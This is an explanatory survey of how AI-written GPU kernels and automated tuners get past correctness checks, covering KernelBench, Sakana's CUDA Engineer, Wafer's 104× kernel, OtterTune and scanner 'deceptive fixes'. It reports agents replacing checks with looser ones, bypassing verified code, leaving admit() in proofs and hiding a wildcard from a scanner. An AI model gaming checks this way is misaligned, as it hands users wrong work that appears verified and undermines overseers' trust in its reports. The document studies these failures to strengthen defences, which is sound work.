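Wei and colleagues relied on tests because existing tools for proving two assembly programs equivalent couldn't handle the loops and branches in their dataset. Such proofs are possible for narrower tasks. LLM-Vectorizer, a tool they mention, uses a language model to rewrite loops so that they process several items at once, then tries to formally verify the result. As in STOKE, the reliability of a candidate's source doesn't matter as long as the proof covers everything the user cares about.

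AI-written GPU kernels are harder to verify because thousands of threads run at once. If two threads use the same memory in an unpredictable order, a fault called a data race, the kernel can give the right answer in one run and the wrong one in the next. *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels* (Martínez and Sorensen, 2026) describes two tools that check kernels after a model has written them. One of them, Volta, tries to prove that two kernels compute the same function and also looks for races and deadlocks, but it accepts only kernels with a certain structure.

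ProofWright uses AI agents to write the proofs as well. On kernels for Level 1 of KernelBench, a benchmark of GPU programming tasks for language models, it proved 74% free of memory errors and data races, but it could prove only 14% computed the right function. The other 86% aren't necessarily wrong, since the agents may have just failed to find a proof. A kernel can also be free of memory errors and data races and still compute the wrong function, so the 74% is a much weaker result than it may appear.

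### Kuiper: verified kernels for 100 tasks

Martínez and Sorensen had agents write the kernel and its proof together, in a language called Kuiper. A Kuiper program contains the code for a kernel and a mathematical statement of what the code computes. For matrix multiplication, the statement gives the value that each cell of the result must have. A verifier checks that the code satisfies the statement for every allowed input, and Kuiper then translates the code into CUDA, Nvidia's language for GPU programs.

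Level 1 consists of 100 single operations, such as matrix multiplication, and the agents, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, produced verified kernels for all of them. For each task, an agent first wrote a kernel and ran it on KernelBench's tests, because a failed test wastes much less effort than a failed proof. It then wrote the specification and the proof, and used the verifier's error messages to correct them. One researcher planned the work, helped when agents were stuck and reviewed every solution.

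The verifier ruled out memory errors and data races in every kernel. It also checked each kernel's result against a specification. Exact specifications, used for simple operations such as taking a maximum, require the output to equal the defined result to the last bit. The paper's text reports 14 exact specifications, but its list of tasks marks 22. The remaining operations, including matrix multiplication, have approximate specifications, which require the kernel to compute the right formula but allow rounding errors of any size.

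Matrix-vector multiplication shows why this omission matters. In KernelBench's version of the task, each output is the sum of 1,048,576 products. A simple kernel that added them from left to right accumulated rounding errors and failed the test. A hand-written kernel of this kind differed from the reference by up to 53.5. Kahan summation, which tracks and corrects for rounding error, reduced the difference to about 0.03. Both methods satisfy the same approximate specification, so the test caught a problem that the proof allowed. Martínez and Sorensen object that the simple kernel isn't wrong, because it uses the right algorithm, and that it isn't obvious in advance which result is more accurate. But the close agreement after Kahan summation suggests that most of the error was in the simple kernel.

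Tests can also accept incorrect code. Martínez and Sorensen found that KernelBench accepted a kernel that left half of its output unwritten.

Some parts of the solutions had no proof. The researchers checked by hand the small piece of ordinary code in each solution that connects the verified kernel to KernelBench. They also accepted without proof a few facts about which parts of the GPU can use a given resource, because the proofs would have been too tedious. The guarantee also depends on the verifier, the translation to CUDA, Nvidia's compiler and the researchers' model of the hardware being correct.

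The specifications also leave out speed and memory use. Most of the kernels are slower than they could be, and Martínez and Sorensen write that the kernels can't yet compete with hand-tuned code. Kuiper removes the proofs when it produces CUDA, so they don't slow the kernels. Kuiper's developers had earlier written verified matrix multiplications that ran as fast as their unverified equivalents, and some were competitive with Nvidia's library. The 100 kernels show that agents can write correct code with proofs, but these agents weren't searching for the fastest kernel. The project therefore provides little evidence about what they would do to a specification if they were optimizing for speed.

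Early on, the agents still repeatedly submitted what Martínez and Sorensen call "phony" solutions. Some called the reference implementation instead of a new kernel. Others used the connecting code to bypass the verified kernel, so the valid proof covered code that never ran. Still others replaced KernelBench's check with one that allowed larger errors. The researchers banned these methods in writing and required every solution to run KernelBench's original check. They also sometimes had a separate "skeptic" agent look for suspicious solutions.

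An agent could also cheat within the proof. The language that Kuiper builds on has an `admit()` command that makes the verifier accept a statement without proof. The agents could use it while drafting, but a text search had to confirm that the finished kernel didn't contain it. A weak specification is harder to detect automatically, because the verifier will accept a statement about a kernel that is true but unhelpful. Martínez and Sorensen found that agents didn't often write weak specifications if their instructions made clear that verification was necessary. They asked agents to reuse existing specifications where possible, which left less for a person to read. A person still reviewed each solution before accepting it.

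## Production experience: tuners of compiler flags, databases and other settings

The Kuiper researchers could state exactly what each kernel had to compute. Companies that tune compiler flags or database settings rarely have an exact specification of everything they care about, so they rely on test runs and on rules about which settings to leave alone.

### How a flag tuner works

Compilers such as GCC let users turn individual optimizations on and off with flags. The standard levels, such as `-O2` and `-O3`, are fixed selections that work reasonably well for most programs, but a particular program may run better with a different one. *Compiler Auto-tuning through Multiple Phase Learning* (Zhu, Hao and Chen, 2023) counts 106 optimizations in GCC 8.3.0, which gives 2^106 combinations, or about 8 × 10^31. A flag tuner therefore tries a small sample, times the compiled programs and uses the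 times to decide what to try next.

Qiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *WarmTuner*, describe a recent tuner for 126 GCC flags. A neural network, trained on records from tuning other programs, takes in the source code and gives each flag a probability of being on. The tuner draws eight configurations from these probabilities, compiles and runs the program with each, and scores them:

reward = running time with `-O3` / running time with the candidate

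A configuration that fails to compile or run gets −1. The tuner then adjusts the probabilities to favor configurations that beat their group's average and draws eight more. After 5,000 seconds of tuning per program, all 30 test programs ran faster than with `-O3`, by a factor of 1.73 on average.

Qiao and colleagues do not describe comparing the tuned program's output with the original's. If a configuration made a program stop early with a wrong answer but no error, the shorter run time would raise the reward.

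### Why relaxed arithmetic looks like free speed

C compilers normally add floating-point numbers in the order the program gives, because rounding makes the result depend on the order. The usual 32-bit format can't represent 16,777,217, so 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 twice therefore leaves it unchanged, but adding the two 1s together first gives 16,777,218.

Summing an array in order is slow because the processor has to finish each addition before it can start the next. GCC's `-ffast-math` lets the compiler regroup the additions, so it can, for example, keep eight running totals and combine them at the end. The `-Ofast` level includes `-ffast-math` along with the optimizations of `-O3`. For most programs the answer changes only in its last digits, and sometimes it becomes more accurate, so the extra speed seems to have no drawback.

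Some programs depend on the exact rules, though. Kahan summation, the method that made one of the Kuiper kernels accurate enough to pass its test, works out the rounding error of each addition and corrects the next one:

```c
y = x - c;
t = sum + y;
c = (t - sum) - y;
sum = t;
```

In exact arithmetic, `c` would always be 0, because `t` is `sum + y`. With `-ffast-math`, the compiler may simplify `c` to 0 and delete the correction.

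The flag also turns on `-ffinite-math-only`, which lets the compiler assume that no value is infinite or NaN ("not a number", the result of operations such as 0/0). Programmers often test for NaN with `x != x`, since NaN is the only value that differs from itself. Under this assumption the test is always false, so the compiler may delete it as it deletes an overflow check.

By default, GCC may delete an overflow check, and the user has to choose an option such as `-fwrapv` to prevent it. The default is safe for the NaN test, which GCC has to keep until somebody relaxes the floating-point rules. A compiler pass has to work within a specification, but a tuner that controls `-ffast-math` can loosen the specification to make the program faster. Whether that speedup is permitted use or an undetected error depends on whether the user would have accepted the looser rules, which can't be determined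 from running time.

Qiao and colleagues measure speedups against `-O3` and reject `-Ofast` as a baseline because it may violate standards, but their tuner can choose `-ffast-math`. The best configuration for `jacobi-1d`, a program that repeatedly updates each number in an array from its neighbors, included that flag and ran 4.94 times as fast as with `-O3`. Some of that speedup may come from the looser arithmetic, but the published averages can't show how much because many other flags varied at the same time. Small rounding differences probably do little harm in this program, but the reward would favor the flag just as strongly in a program that relied on Kahan summation.

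### What random combinations of flags break

Flags that are safe individually can cause failures in combination, because compiler developers test unusual combinations much less than the standard optimization levels. *A Collective Knowledge workflow for collaborative research into multi-objective autotuning* (Fursin, Lokhmotov and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that tunes programs on volunteers' devices and shares the results. It reports that about 10–15% of random flag combinations crashed the compiler or produced programs that crashed or gave incorrect output. At that rate, a session of 150 combinations, as in several of the paper's examples, would include 15 to 22 failures.

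The 10–15% includes both failures that any tuner would notice and wrong answers that many would miss. The bug described in detail was easy to notice because GCC 4.9.2 crashed while compiling an image-processing program with 13 options. The system reduced these to two, `-O3` and `-fcheck-data-deps`. The second makes GCC compare two of its own analyses and stop if they disagree. GCC 7.1.0 no longer had the bug.

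A flag that relaxes arithmetic may allow a program's output to change, so incorrect output doesn't always mean that the compiler has a bug. One of the 23 best flag combinations that the volunteers' devices found for GCC 4.9.2 included `-ffinite-math-only`. That combination was the best choice for one program and the worst for two.

Since then, flag tuners have become much better at searching, but the published designs do little to check correctness. Qiao and colleagues' tuner checks that the program compiles and runs. Zhu and colleagues shorten tuning by predicting running times from a few dozen measurements, so most candidates never run during the search and produce no output to check.

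### Comparing outputs in Google's XLA compiler

XLA translates machine-learning models into code for several kinds of processor, including TPUs, Google's AI chips. It splits large arrays into blocks that fit in a chip's fast memory, and block size strongly affects speed. According to *TpuGraphs* (2023), Google tunes block sizes daily for its most heavily used kernels, saving about 2% of its total TPU computing time.

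Cano, Saadat and colleagues (*XLA from the Trenches*, 2026) added a check to this daily tuning. Whenever the tuner times a candidate on a TPU, it also compares the candidate's output with that of the compiler's default configuration and reports differences larger than a small tolerance. The comparison adds almost no work because the tuner has to run each candidate anyway.

The check flagged two bugs that later harmed customers. The first was in kernels that combine a convolution, a common operation in image models, with a sum. Such a kernel may visit the same block of output several times. It should set the running total on the first visit and add to it on later ones, so XLA keeps a small record of the visited blocks. To save a few bytes, XLA left out this record when one particular loop ran only once. But another loop ran twice, so the second visit overwrote the partial sums from the first.

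The daily tuning detected the discrepancy a few days before a customer's evaluation scores fell by a factor of 100, but the engineers had not fixed it by then. They gave higher priority to the next report of this kind, which concerned another running total. The compiler initialized that total only at the start of a loop, when it should have done so at several points. A fix was already on its way by the time a customer's search system was silently losing about 30% of its top-ranked results.

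These bugs had escaped a test suite of nearly 200,000 cases, each run on several kinds of hardware. A tuner is good at finding them because it tries unusual block sizes on the operations that customers use. It would also be good at exploiting them if nobody compared the outputs, since code that skips part of the work is often faster.

Cano and colleagues report more than 142 resolved compiler bugs and another 103 fixes under review, but these totals cover their whole project, not just the tuner's check. The project also includes a generator of random test programs and large teams of AI agents that study the compiler's code, look for errors and draft fixes. Without guidance, the agents mostly reported crashes, which are easy to find, and the engineers had to steer them towards silent errors.

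### What a comparison of outputs misses

One of the errors that Cano and colleagues found shows the limits of using the default configuration as the standard of correctness. Some models deliberately round a 32-bit number to 16 bits and subtract the result from the original to find out how much the rounding lost:

r = x − f32(f16(x))

If `x` is 0.1, the nearest 16-bit value is about 0.0999756, so `r` should be about 0.0000244. XLA kept the number in a 32-bit register and skipped both conversions, so it computed `x − x`. In one test, all 131,072 results were zero, though nearly all should have been nonzero.

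The conversions look redundant, like the correction in Kahan summation, but the program depends on the rounding error they create. The problem here was excess precision, the opposite of the problem in some AI-written kernels, which gain speed by using too little precision.

A separate diagnostic process found this error by comparing the kernel with a slower reference. The tuner's check would probably have missed it, because XLA skipped the conversions by default, so the default and the candidates would both have produced zero. Ordinary debugging also failed, because when engineers split the kernel to inspect its intermediate values, XLA stored them in 16-bit memory, which restored the rounding and made the error disappear.

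Differences that fall within a tolerance can also matter. *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026) examines AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures and ranks several predictions for each protein. On GPUs, XLA chooses between kernels by timing them during compilation, so two compilations of the same program can use different kernels and round slightly differently.

In an experiment with 300 predictions on one type of Nvidia GPU, recompiling the program changed the top-ranked prediction in about 7% of cases. With the tuner off, all 300 output files were identical, and a run took only about 1% longer. The tuner gained almost no speed here and made the results harder to reproduce, an effect that its timings don't measure.

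### Databases and the disk

Comparing outputs is even less useful for detecting the best-known danger in database tuning, because a database with unsafe settings returns the same answers as a safe one until the machine crashes.

Databases normally guarantee durability, meaning that a transaction survives a crash once the database has confirmed it. PostgreSQL records each change in a log before it updates the data files, and it forces the log onto disk before it confirms the transaction, which is slow. The PostgreSQL manual page *Non-Durable Settings* lists ways to make the database "run much faster" for users who don't need this guarantee.

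OtterTune was a commercial service that used machine learning to tune PostgreSQL and MySQL databases. Van Aken (2021), in *How to prevent machine learning from wrecking your database*, wrote that its algorithms will learn to turn off disk writes at commit, the moment when the database confirms a transaction, because this makes the database faster. The algorithm can't tell whether the risk of losing data is acceptable, because that is "an external cost that it cannot measure". OtterTune therefore barred it from changing such settings, including these four:

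| Setting | What it normally does | What a crash can do without it |
|---|---|---|
| `fsync` (PostgreSQL) | makes the operating system write changes to disk | corrupt the database beyond repair |
| `full_page_writes` (PostgreSQL) | logs a full copy of each page on its first change after a checkpoint | leave corrupted pages, possibly unnoticed |
| `innodb_doublewrite` (MySQL) | writes each page to a separate area before its final place | leave half-written pages with no good copy |
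| `innodb_flush_log_at_trx_commit` (MySQL) | by default, forces the log to disk at every commit | lose the latest transactions |

A database reads and writes its data in fixed-size blocks called pages. If the power fails during a write, the page on disk may be partly old and partly new, and the database needs an intact copy to repair it. The settings `full_page_writes` and `innodb_doublewrite` both make the database save that copy.

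Turning off PostgreSQL's `synchronous_commit` also trades safety for speed, but the possible damage is milder. It can lose recent transactions but doesn't corrupt the data. The loss can happen even if only the database software crashes, whereas turning off `fsync` is dangerous only if the whole operating system goes down.

Van Aken's article is a developer's account of why the service had a rule. It includes no cases of customer data loss and no measurements from a tuner that could change these settings. But the prediction rests mostly on the fact that the settings make databases faster, which PostgreSQL's manual confirms.

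### A crash the benchmark never sees

An invented example shows how a real gain in throughput can still be a bad bargain. A shop spends $30,000 a year on database servers. Turning off `fsync` raises throughput by 50%, so two thirds of the servers can do the same work and the shop saves $10,000. Power failures and operating-system crashes happen once every two years on average. One in five of them corrupts the database, and going back to the last backup costs $200,000 in lost orders and downtime. The expected loss per year is

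0.5 × 0.2 × $200,000 = $20,000,

which is twice the saving.

A tuner would almost never observe this loss. Two years contain about 1,050,000 minutes, so a ten-minute benchmark has roughly a 1 in 105,000 chance of coinciding with a crash. A session of 100 such benchmarks has about a 1 in 1,000 chance, and four out of five crashes would do no damage. Every benchmark would show the 50% gain. Running more of them would make the estimate of the gain more precise but would add little information about the risk.

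Suppose the shop turns off `synchronous_commit` instead and saves the same $10,000. If crashes of every kind, including those of the database software, happen once a year, and each loses a few orders that cost $500 to put right, the shop comes out $9,500 ahead. A bank that had confirmed a few large transfers just before a crash could lose far more than it saved. Benchmark results would be the same for the shop and the bank, so Van Aken leaves the decision to a person.

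### Blocked settings and permitted ranges

Blocking a setting is easy and reliable, and nobody has to decide how much speed would justify losing data. But it protects only against dangers somebody has thought of, and the optimizer may find another way to get the same gain. PostgreSQL's list also includes keeping the whole database in memory and creating "unlogged" tables, which skip the log and aren't safe in a crash. OtterTune could do neither because it adjusted only settings, but an AI agent with a command line and permission to change the database could do both while leaving `fsync` on.

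OtterTune also limited the values of the settings it was allowed to change. It collected information about the customer's hardware and suggested a range for each setting, since a database may crash if it tries to use more memory than the machine has. Some timeout settings had limits too. Users could change the ranges and choose which settings to tune, either when they connected a database or later.

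Restricting each setting to a range doesn't prevent bad combinations. In PostgreSQL, `work_mem` limits the memory that one sorting operation may use before it writes to disk, and `max_connections` limits the number of simultaneous connections. On a server with 8 gigabytes of memory, 64 megabytes and 200 connections both look reasonable. But if all 200 connections sort at the same time and each uses its full 64 megabytes, they need 12.8 gigabytes. A benchmark with 16 simulated users would need only about 1 gigabyte and run without trouble.

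### AI agents that tune systems

Language-model agents now do some of this tuning. Clear documented cases of an agent weakening durability, isolation, security or resource limits to reach a performance target are hard to find, though company incident reports may contain some. Most of the evidence comes from the targets researchers give these agents, which often don't penalize such changes, and from insecure configurations that models write even without a performance target.

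Lin, Li and colleagues built PerfEvolve, which gives an agent step-by-step procedures for tuning PostgreSQL (*A Case for Agentic Tuning*, 2026). They first varied 116 settings one at a time in about 6,300 benchmark runs and found that only 15 changed performance by more than 5%. For each of the 15, they recorded a "safe" range in which the database neither crashed nor lost more than half its throughput.

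GPTuner, an earlier tuner that uses a language model to extract advice from manuals, wasted 19–32% of its trials on configurations that crashed or ran very slowly. With the new ranges, every trial was valid. But this definition of safety covers only what happens during a benchmark. Turning off `fsync` would normally pass because it causes no crash and makes the database faster.

The benchmark can also be too narrow. Lin and colleagues found a configuration that raised throughput by 35.2% on a workload of mostly reads. The same configuration was 4.3% slower on a workload with many writes and up to 18.6% slower on one that analyzes large amounts of data. A company whose workload changes after tuning could end up with a slower database than it started with.

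*TuneAgent* (2025) describes an agent that tunes the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Its training reward covers the format of its answers, the validity of the settings and their expected performance. For a yes-or-no setting, either value earns the validity reward if it is compatible with the other settings. Linux has many such settings for security protections, some of which slow the system down, and no part of the reward favors keeping them on.

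The performance term is also weak because it uses another language model's estimate of how a configuration will perform, to avoid running benchmarks throughout training. The agent can therefore earn a reward for a change that looks fast but isn't. An agent trained with this incentive may still leave the protections alone.

### AI-written infrastructure code

Many companies describe their cloud systems in text files, an approach called infrastructure as code. As soon as a company applies such a file, a mistake in it can expose a storage area or give a program too much access.

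Models often make these mistakes. *Can Developers rely on LLMs for Secure IaC Development?* (2026) reports that when researchers explicitly asked for secure code, 44% of ChatGPT's answers and 34% of Gemini's contained patterns associated with security problems, without a warning. *IaC Generation with LLMs* (2025) cites a study that found similar flaws in more than 35% of ChatGPT's configuration files for Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many machines.

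These figures are weak evidence of specification gaming, because the models had no score that they could raise by writing insecure code. The figures also may not show that models are more careless than people. *Compared to What?* (2026) objects that most such studies have no human baseline, so a high count could also mean that models write more infrastructure per file, or that the scanner flags nearly everything. People often write poor files too. One survey found overly broad administrator rights in 84.5% of the repositories it examined that used Terraform, a popular tool for infrastructure code.

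*TerraProbe* (Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas, 2026), which cites that survey, comes closer to a case of gaming. The researchers gave three models Terraform files along with a warning from Checkov, a security scanner, and asked for a minimal fix. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite cleared the warning in 80 of 96 files. The researchers then judged whether the fix had removed the danger in each file for which Terraform could work out the resulting changes.

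Among the 14 real-world files that reached this stage, Gemini left the danger in place in 10, GPT-4o in 9 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 8. Typically, a policy used the wildcard `*` to grant access to every resource, and the model rearranged the policy so that the scanner no longer recognized the wildcard but the access stayed the same. Alsaid and colleagues call this a "deceptive fix", though their definition doesn't require intent to deceive. If the scanner is the acceptance check and the company's security policy is the specification, such a fix is an undetected error.

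These numbers may not generalize. All three models are old, and nine of Gemini's 10 deceptive fixes involved the same check. The researchers identify that check as CKV2_AWS_11, which seems to be Checkov's name for a rule about network logging, so the description of the check may be wrong. When the researchers supplied missing dependencies so that Terraform could process more of the real-world files, they judged 31 of Gemini's fixes and found none deceptive. They also found none among the 23 files in which they had planted a flaw themselves.

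Rejecting any fix that triggered a new warning from another of the scanner's rules would have caught nine of Gemini's 10 deceptive fixes, but it would also have rejected 10 of its 23 correct fixes to the planted flaws. Alsaid and colleagues suggest using a policy simulator to compare the permissions before and after a repair. Moving a wildcard to another part of the file wouldn't affect that comparison unless it also changed who had access.

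## Case reports: AI-written GPU kernels that passed without doing the work

AI systems have written GPU kernels that computed little or nothing but still passed benchmarks' correctness checks and scored enormous speedups. These benchmarks run the code and compare its results with the correct ones. That should make them much harder to cheat than a security scanner, which only looks for patterns in a file, so a rearranged policy can get past it.

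Most of these cases come from KernelBench, which gives a model a reference version of each task in PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library. According to Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench*, the benchmark runs the model's kernel on random inputs, compares the outputs with those of the reference, and times both. To allow for rounding, each number in the output passes if

|reference − candidate| ≤ t + t × |candidate|,

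where t, the tolerance, is a small number such as 0.01. The score is the speedup over the reference.

### Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, the Japanese startup Sakana AI announced a system that writes GPU kernels. According to *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025), language models propose four new versions of a kernel, and the system tests and times them. In the next prompt, the system shows the models up to five kernels that passed, from slowest to fastest, and requests a better one. The launch post, quoted in Clark's *Import AI 401*, claimed "speedups as high as 10—100x" over PyTorch.

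Sakana also published more than 17,000 kernels that had passed its tests, so other people could try them. Twitter user @main_horse tried them and helped show that some had passed without doing the required computation. Halfacree (2025), in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, reproduces the statement Sakana issued within days, which apologized to readers and said the system "had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. Sakana had known of a form of the problem before the launch. Halfacree's original article mentions that the company had thrown out some early results because the system was reusing output from an earlier PyTorch run.

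Sakana's statement doesn't explain the exploit, but porridgeraisin, a commenter on Hacker News, reconstructed how one such kernel worked. In simplified form, the evaluation ran these two lines:

```python
expected = torch.tril(torch.matmul(A, B))
result = candidate(A, B)
```

1. `matmul` multiplies two matrices and stores the product in a block of GPU memory.
2. `tril` writes a copy to a second block, with zeros in place of everything above the diagonal. Nothing needs the first block any more, so PyTorch marks it as free, but doesn't erase it.
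3. The candidate asks for an uninitialized block of the same size to hold its output. PyTorch gives it the block it has just freed.
4. The candidate returns that block without writing to it, and the contents match the expected result.

The leftover product is the right answer only if it already has zeros above the diagonal. It always does when `A` and `B` both have zeros there, as they do in one KernelBench task. For example, multiplying the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (2, 3) by the one with rows (4, 0) and (5, 6) gives (4, 0) and (23, 18), which `tril` leaves unchanged. A stricter tolerance wouldn't catch this, because the leftover numbers are exactly right. Running the candidate before the reference would catch it, as would filling free memory with meaningless values before the candidate runs.

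METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported what was probably the same fault six days before the date on Sakana's paper. METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) reports removing one result that was "way too fast". METR believed that `torch.empty`, the PyTorch function that supplies uninitialized memory, had reused the block holding the reference solution. METR found the fault by reading the models' solutions, not through an automatic check. Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* now lists kernels that do nothing and reuse memory among the common tricks KernelBench's developers have seen.

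If porridgeraisin's reconstruction is right, the comparison ran and the clock was accurate, so the gain came from an undetected error, not tampering. The kernel would return wrong results in any program that hadn't just computed the answer another way.

The result could have arisen without any model planning it, although Sakana wrote that its system had found a way to "cheat". Programs ordinarily request uninitialized memory for output that a kernel is about to fill. If a bug then kept the kernel from starting, the program would return the right answer by accident. Sakana's search would keep that kernel because it passed the test and ran faster than any kernel that did the work, and would show it to the models as the best example so far. The case shows that the check accepted kernels that hadn't computed their results, and that selection for speed favors such kernels.

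### Revised figures and a rebuilt benchmark

The revised version of *The AI CUDA Engineer* reports the exploit in "a small percentage of cases" but gives no number. It reports a median speedup of 1.34× over all 250 tasks, or 1.52× over the 186 tasks where the system at least matched PyTorch. It still reports speedups of 50× or more for a few operations. Sakana's researchers described a different problem with these speedups later that year.

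In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) checked KernelBench's first two levels for flawed tasks. Their list includes all four Level 2 kernels that the earlier paper had highlighted, with optimized speedups of 7× to 85×.

One of the four tasks performs a convolution, averages the result over its channels and then applies softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into positive fractions that add up to 1:

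softmax(x)ᵢ = e^(xᵢ) / (e^(x₁) + … + e^(xₙ)).

After the averaging, each list has only one number, so its softmax is e^x / e^x = 1 whatever the convolution produced. The reference then applies another function and a scaling factor, which turn every 1 into the same constant. A newer version of Sakana's system wrote a kernel for this task that ran 123.6 times as fast as PyTorch. Its code still contains the convolution loops but never uses their result. Instead, it writes the constant, with a comment that softmax of a single value is "always 1.0". A compiler can delete such unused loops, which would explain the speed.

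This kernel is correct for every ordinary input, so it is a case of permitted use. The task's designers wanted to test whether a model could write a fast convolution, but their specification could be met without one.

Another kernel, 51 times as fast as PyTorch, multiplies a diagonal matrix by an ordinary one. The PyTorch reference builds the whole diagonal matrix, nearly all of it zeros, and does a full matrix multiplication. With 4,096 rows and columns, this takes about 69 billion multiplications. The kernel scales each row of the ordinary matrix by the matching diagonal entry, which takes only 17 million. Anyone whose code matched the reference would get the speedup, but they could get most of it by changing one line of PyTorch.

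The newer system's average speedup on the 200 tasks in the first two levels was 3.13×, but it fell to 1.49× when Lange and colleagues excluded the flawed tasks. They excluded more than 40% of the tasks, most of them only because Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged the reference code to be wasteful, so the drop doesn't measure cheating. They excluded the rest, using criteria adapted from METR, because the outputs were too small, too uniform or too little affected by the input.

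The benchmark robust-kbench tests each kernel with several input sizes and several sets of starting values, so a kernel can't pass by working for a single case. Some of its tasks also cover the backward pass, which computes the gradients used to train a neural network. The largest speedups on it were around 2.5×, and some kernels lost their speed advantage on input sizes they hadn't been tuned for.

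The researchers also had language models check each kernel for errors before running it. On sets of 30 kernels, half of them faulty, the models were right 82% of the time about compilation errors, 80% about memory errors and 73% about wrong numerical results. This helps save GPU time, but if an optimizer tried hundreds of kernels, the models would miss many faulty ones.

### Wafer's 104× kernel

In January 2026, Wafer, a startup whose AI agent writes GPU kernels, described one that passed both KernelBench's comparison and the company's additional defenses. The agent had to combine three operations on an AMD MI300X: matrix multiplication, dropout (which sets random values to zero during training) and softmax. According to Wafer's *Case Study* (2026), its kernel scored a speedup of 104.89×.

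The fault was in the kernel's use of shared memory, a small, fast area that a group of threads can use together. The MI300X allows each group 65,536 bytes. The kernel's main array held 16,384 numbers of four bytes each, which took up all of it. The kernel also declared two small arrays of 32 numbers for intermediate results:

16,384 × 4 + 2 × 32 × 4 = 65,792 bytes,

or 256 bytes too many. Version 6 of ROCm, AMD's software for running GPU programs, launched the kernel anyway. It returned garbage after 0.020 milliseconds.

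The garbage passed because the correct answers were tiny. Each row of the output has 16,384 values that add up to 1, so the average is about 0.00006. Wafer's tolerance was 0.001. A kernel that returned only zeros would typically be wrong by 0.00006, about a sixteenth of the tolerance. Fewer than 1,000 values in a row can exceed 0.001, so zeros would pass in more than 93% of positions for any input. With random inputs, which tend to spread the total fairly evenly, zeros could easily pass everywhere, though garbage containing large numbers would still fail.

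Wafer's engineers noticed the kernel because the speedup looked wrong. A simple way to test such a suspicion is to work out the shortest time the hardware could take. Scaling Intelligence Lab recommends this estimate:

minimum time = the larger of (operations / peak arithmetic rate) and (bytes moved / peak memory speed).

Arithmetic alone shows that Wafer's kernel could not have done the full multiplication. The multiplication involves 128 rows, each with 16,384 inputs and 16,384 outputs, so it needs 128 × 16,384 × 16,384, or about 34.4 billion, multiply-and-add steps. Hardware makers count each step as two operations, which makes 68.7 billion. AMD lists the MI300X's peak as 163.4 trillion 32-bit operations per second, so the multiplication takes at least 0.42 milliseconds. The kernel's reported time was one twenty-first of that.

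Wafer's post greatly overstates the implied speed as roughly 1,000 times the chip's peak. Its own figure of 1.7 quadrillion operations per second, which counts each multiply-and-add as one operation, is only about 10 times the peak. The post's conclusion still holds, because PyTorch's version must have taken about 2.1 milliseconds, and no kernel that did the full multiplication in 32-bit arithmetic could have been more than about five times as fast.

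The timing also suggests that Wafer's explanation is incomplete. Wafer says the two small arrays were reading and writing uninitialized memory. But the kernel uses those arrays only for the softmax, after the multiplication, so bad values in them couldn't have made the multiplication faster. The kernel probably never completed the multiplication. Wafer doesn't establish what was in the output when the benchmark read it.

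When the engineers retested the kernel by hand, it passed again. Their defenses already ran each kernel several times to check that its timing was consistent, but discarded the outputs. Wafer now requires the outputs to match bit for bit. This check caught the kernel because leftover data in memory tends to change between runs. Wafer also clears PyTorch's cached memory between runs to make such changes more likely.

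Comparing repeated runs can't catch a kernel that is wrong in the same way every time, such as one that always returns zeros. It can also reject a correct kernel whose threads add to a shared total in a varying order, because the rounding then varies too.

ROCm 7 checks a kernel's memory request before launching it and rejects this one. The effect of the mistake therefore depended on the version of third-party software, as it did when a newer C compiler removed developers' overflow checks, but here the newer version was safer.

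Wafer calls the case reward hacking, but the code looks more like an ordinary mistake, since the main array fits the limit exactly and the agent seems to have forgotten the two small ones. The only account is Wafer's, and it includes none of the agent's reasoning, so readers can't tell from it what the agent was trying to do.

### Softmax over 393,216 numbers

The softmax values in one of KernelBench's own tasks are much smaller than Wafer's, which were already small. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (Agarwal, Garg and Singhal, 2026) tested several language models on the first 60 tasks of Level 1. Task 23 applies softmax to 4,096 rows of 393,216 numbers each, so the average correct value is 1/393,216, or about 0.0000025. The tests used 16-bit numbers, for which KernelBench sets the tolerance at 0.01, nearly 4,000 times that average.

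Two kernels for this task passed with wrong output. One divided each row into chunks of 1,024 numbers and applied softmax to every chunk separately. Each chunk then added up to 1, so each row added up to 384, the number of chunks. The values were about 384 times too large, but still far below the tolerance:

| Output | Typical value | Row total | Error relative to correct size | Passes at 0.01 | Passes at 0.0001 |
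|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.0000025 | 1 | 0 | yes | yes |
| All zeros | 0 | 0 | 1 | yes | yes |
| Softmax by chunks | 0.00098 | 384 | about 383 | yes | no |

The last column is KernelBench's tolerance for 32-bit numbers. At that tolerance, the chunked version would fail, but zeros would still pass. Across the 60 tasks, zeros pass on four at the 16-bit tolerance and on two at the 32-bit tolerance.

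The chunked kernel scored a believable speedup of 1.741×, and Agarwal and colleagues considered it their best result for two days. Estimating the hardware's limits wouldn't have exposed it, because that only catches kernels that are impossibly fast.

The other kernel scored an impossibly fast 283×, but it wrote only 0.3% of its output, or about 5 million of 1.6 billion numbers. Its rows added up to 0.0026. Agarwal and colleagues don't say what the unwritten memory held. It could have held zeros or a leftover copy of the answer, since any numbers within about 0.01 of the right ones would pass.

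Softmax does little arithmetic, so its speed depends mostly on how fast the GPU can move data. At two bytes per number, the task has to read 3.2 gigabytes and write another 3.2. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that their GPU, an Nvidia A100, can move about 1.5 terabytes per second in practice, so the task takes at least 4.3 milliseconds. A real speedup of 283× would require the baseline to take 1.2 seconds, but a decent softmax takes at most a few times the minimum.

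KernelBench also has a check against cheating, which searches the code for calls to existing libraries. Neither kernel made any, so neither set it off. Agarwal and colleagues propose three other checks:

- **Relative error.** The total error must be less than 2% of the size of the correct output, and the largest single error less than 5% of the largest correct value. Zeros have a relative error of 100%.
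- **Coverage.** The kernel must fill about as much of its output as the reference does. The comparison with the reference matters because some correct outputs are mostly or partly zeros. One genuinely faster kernel, for multiplying triangular matrices, wrote only 50.01% of its output.
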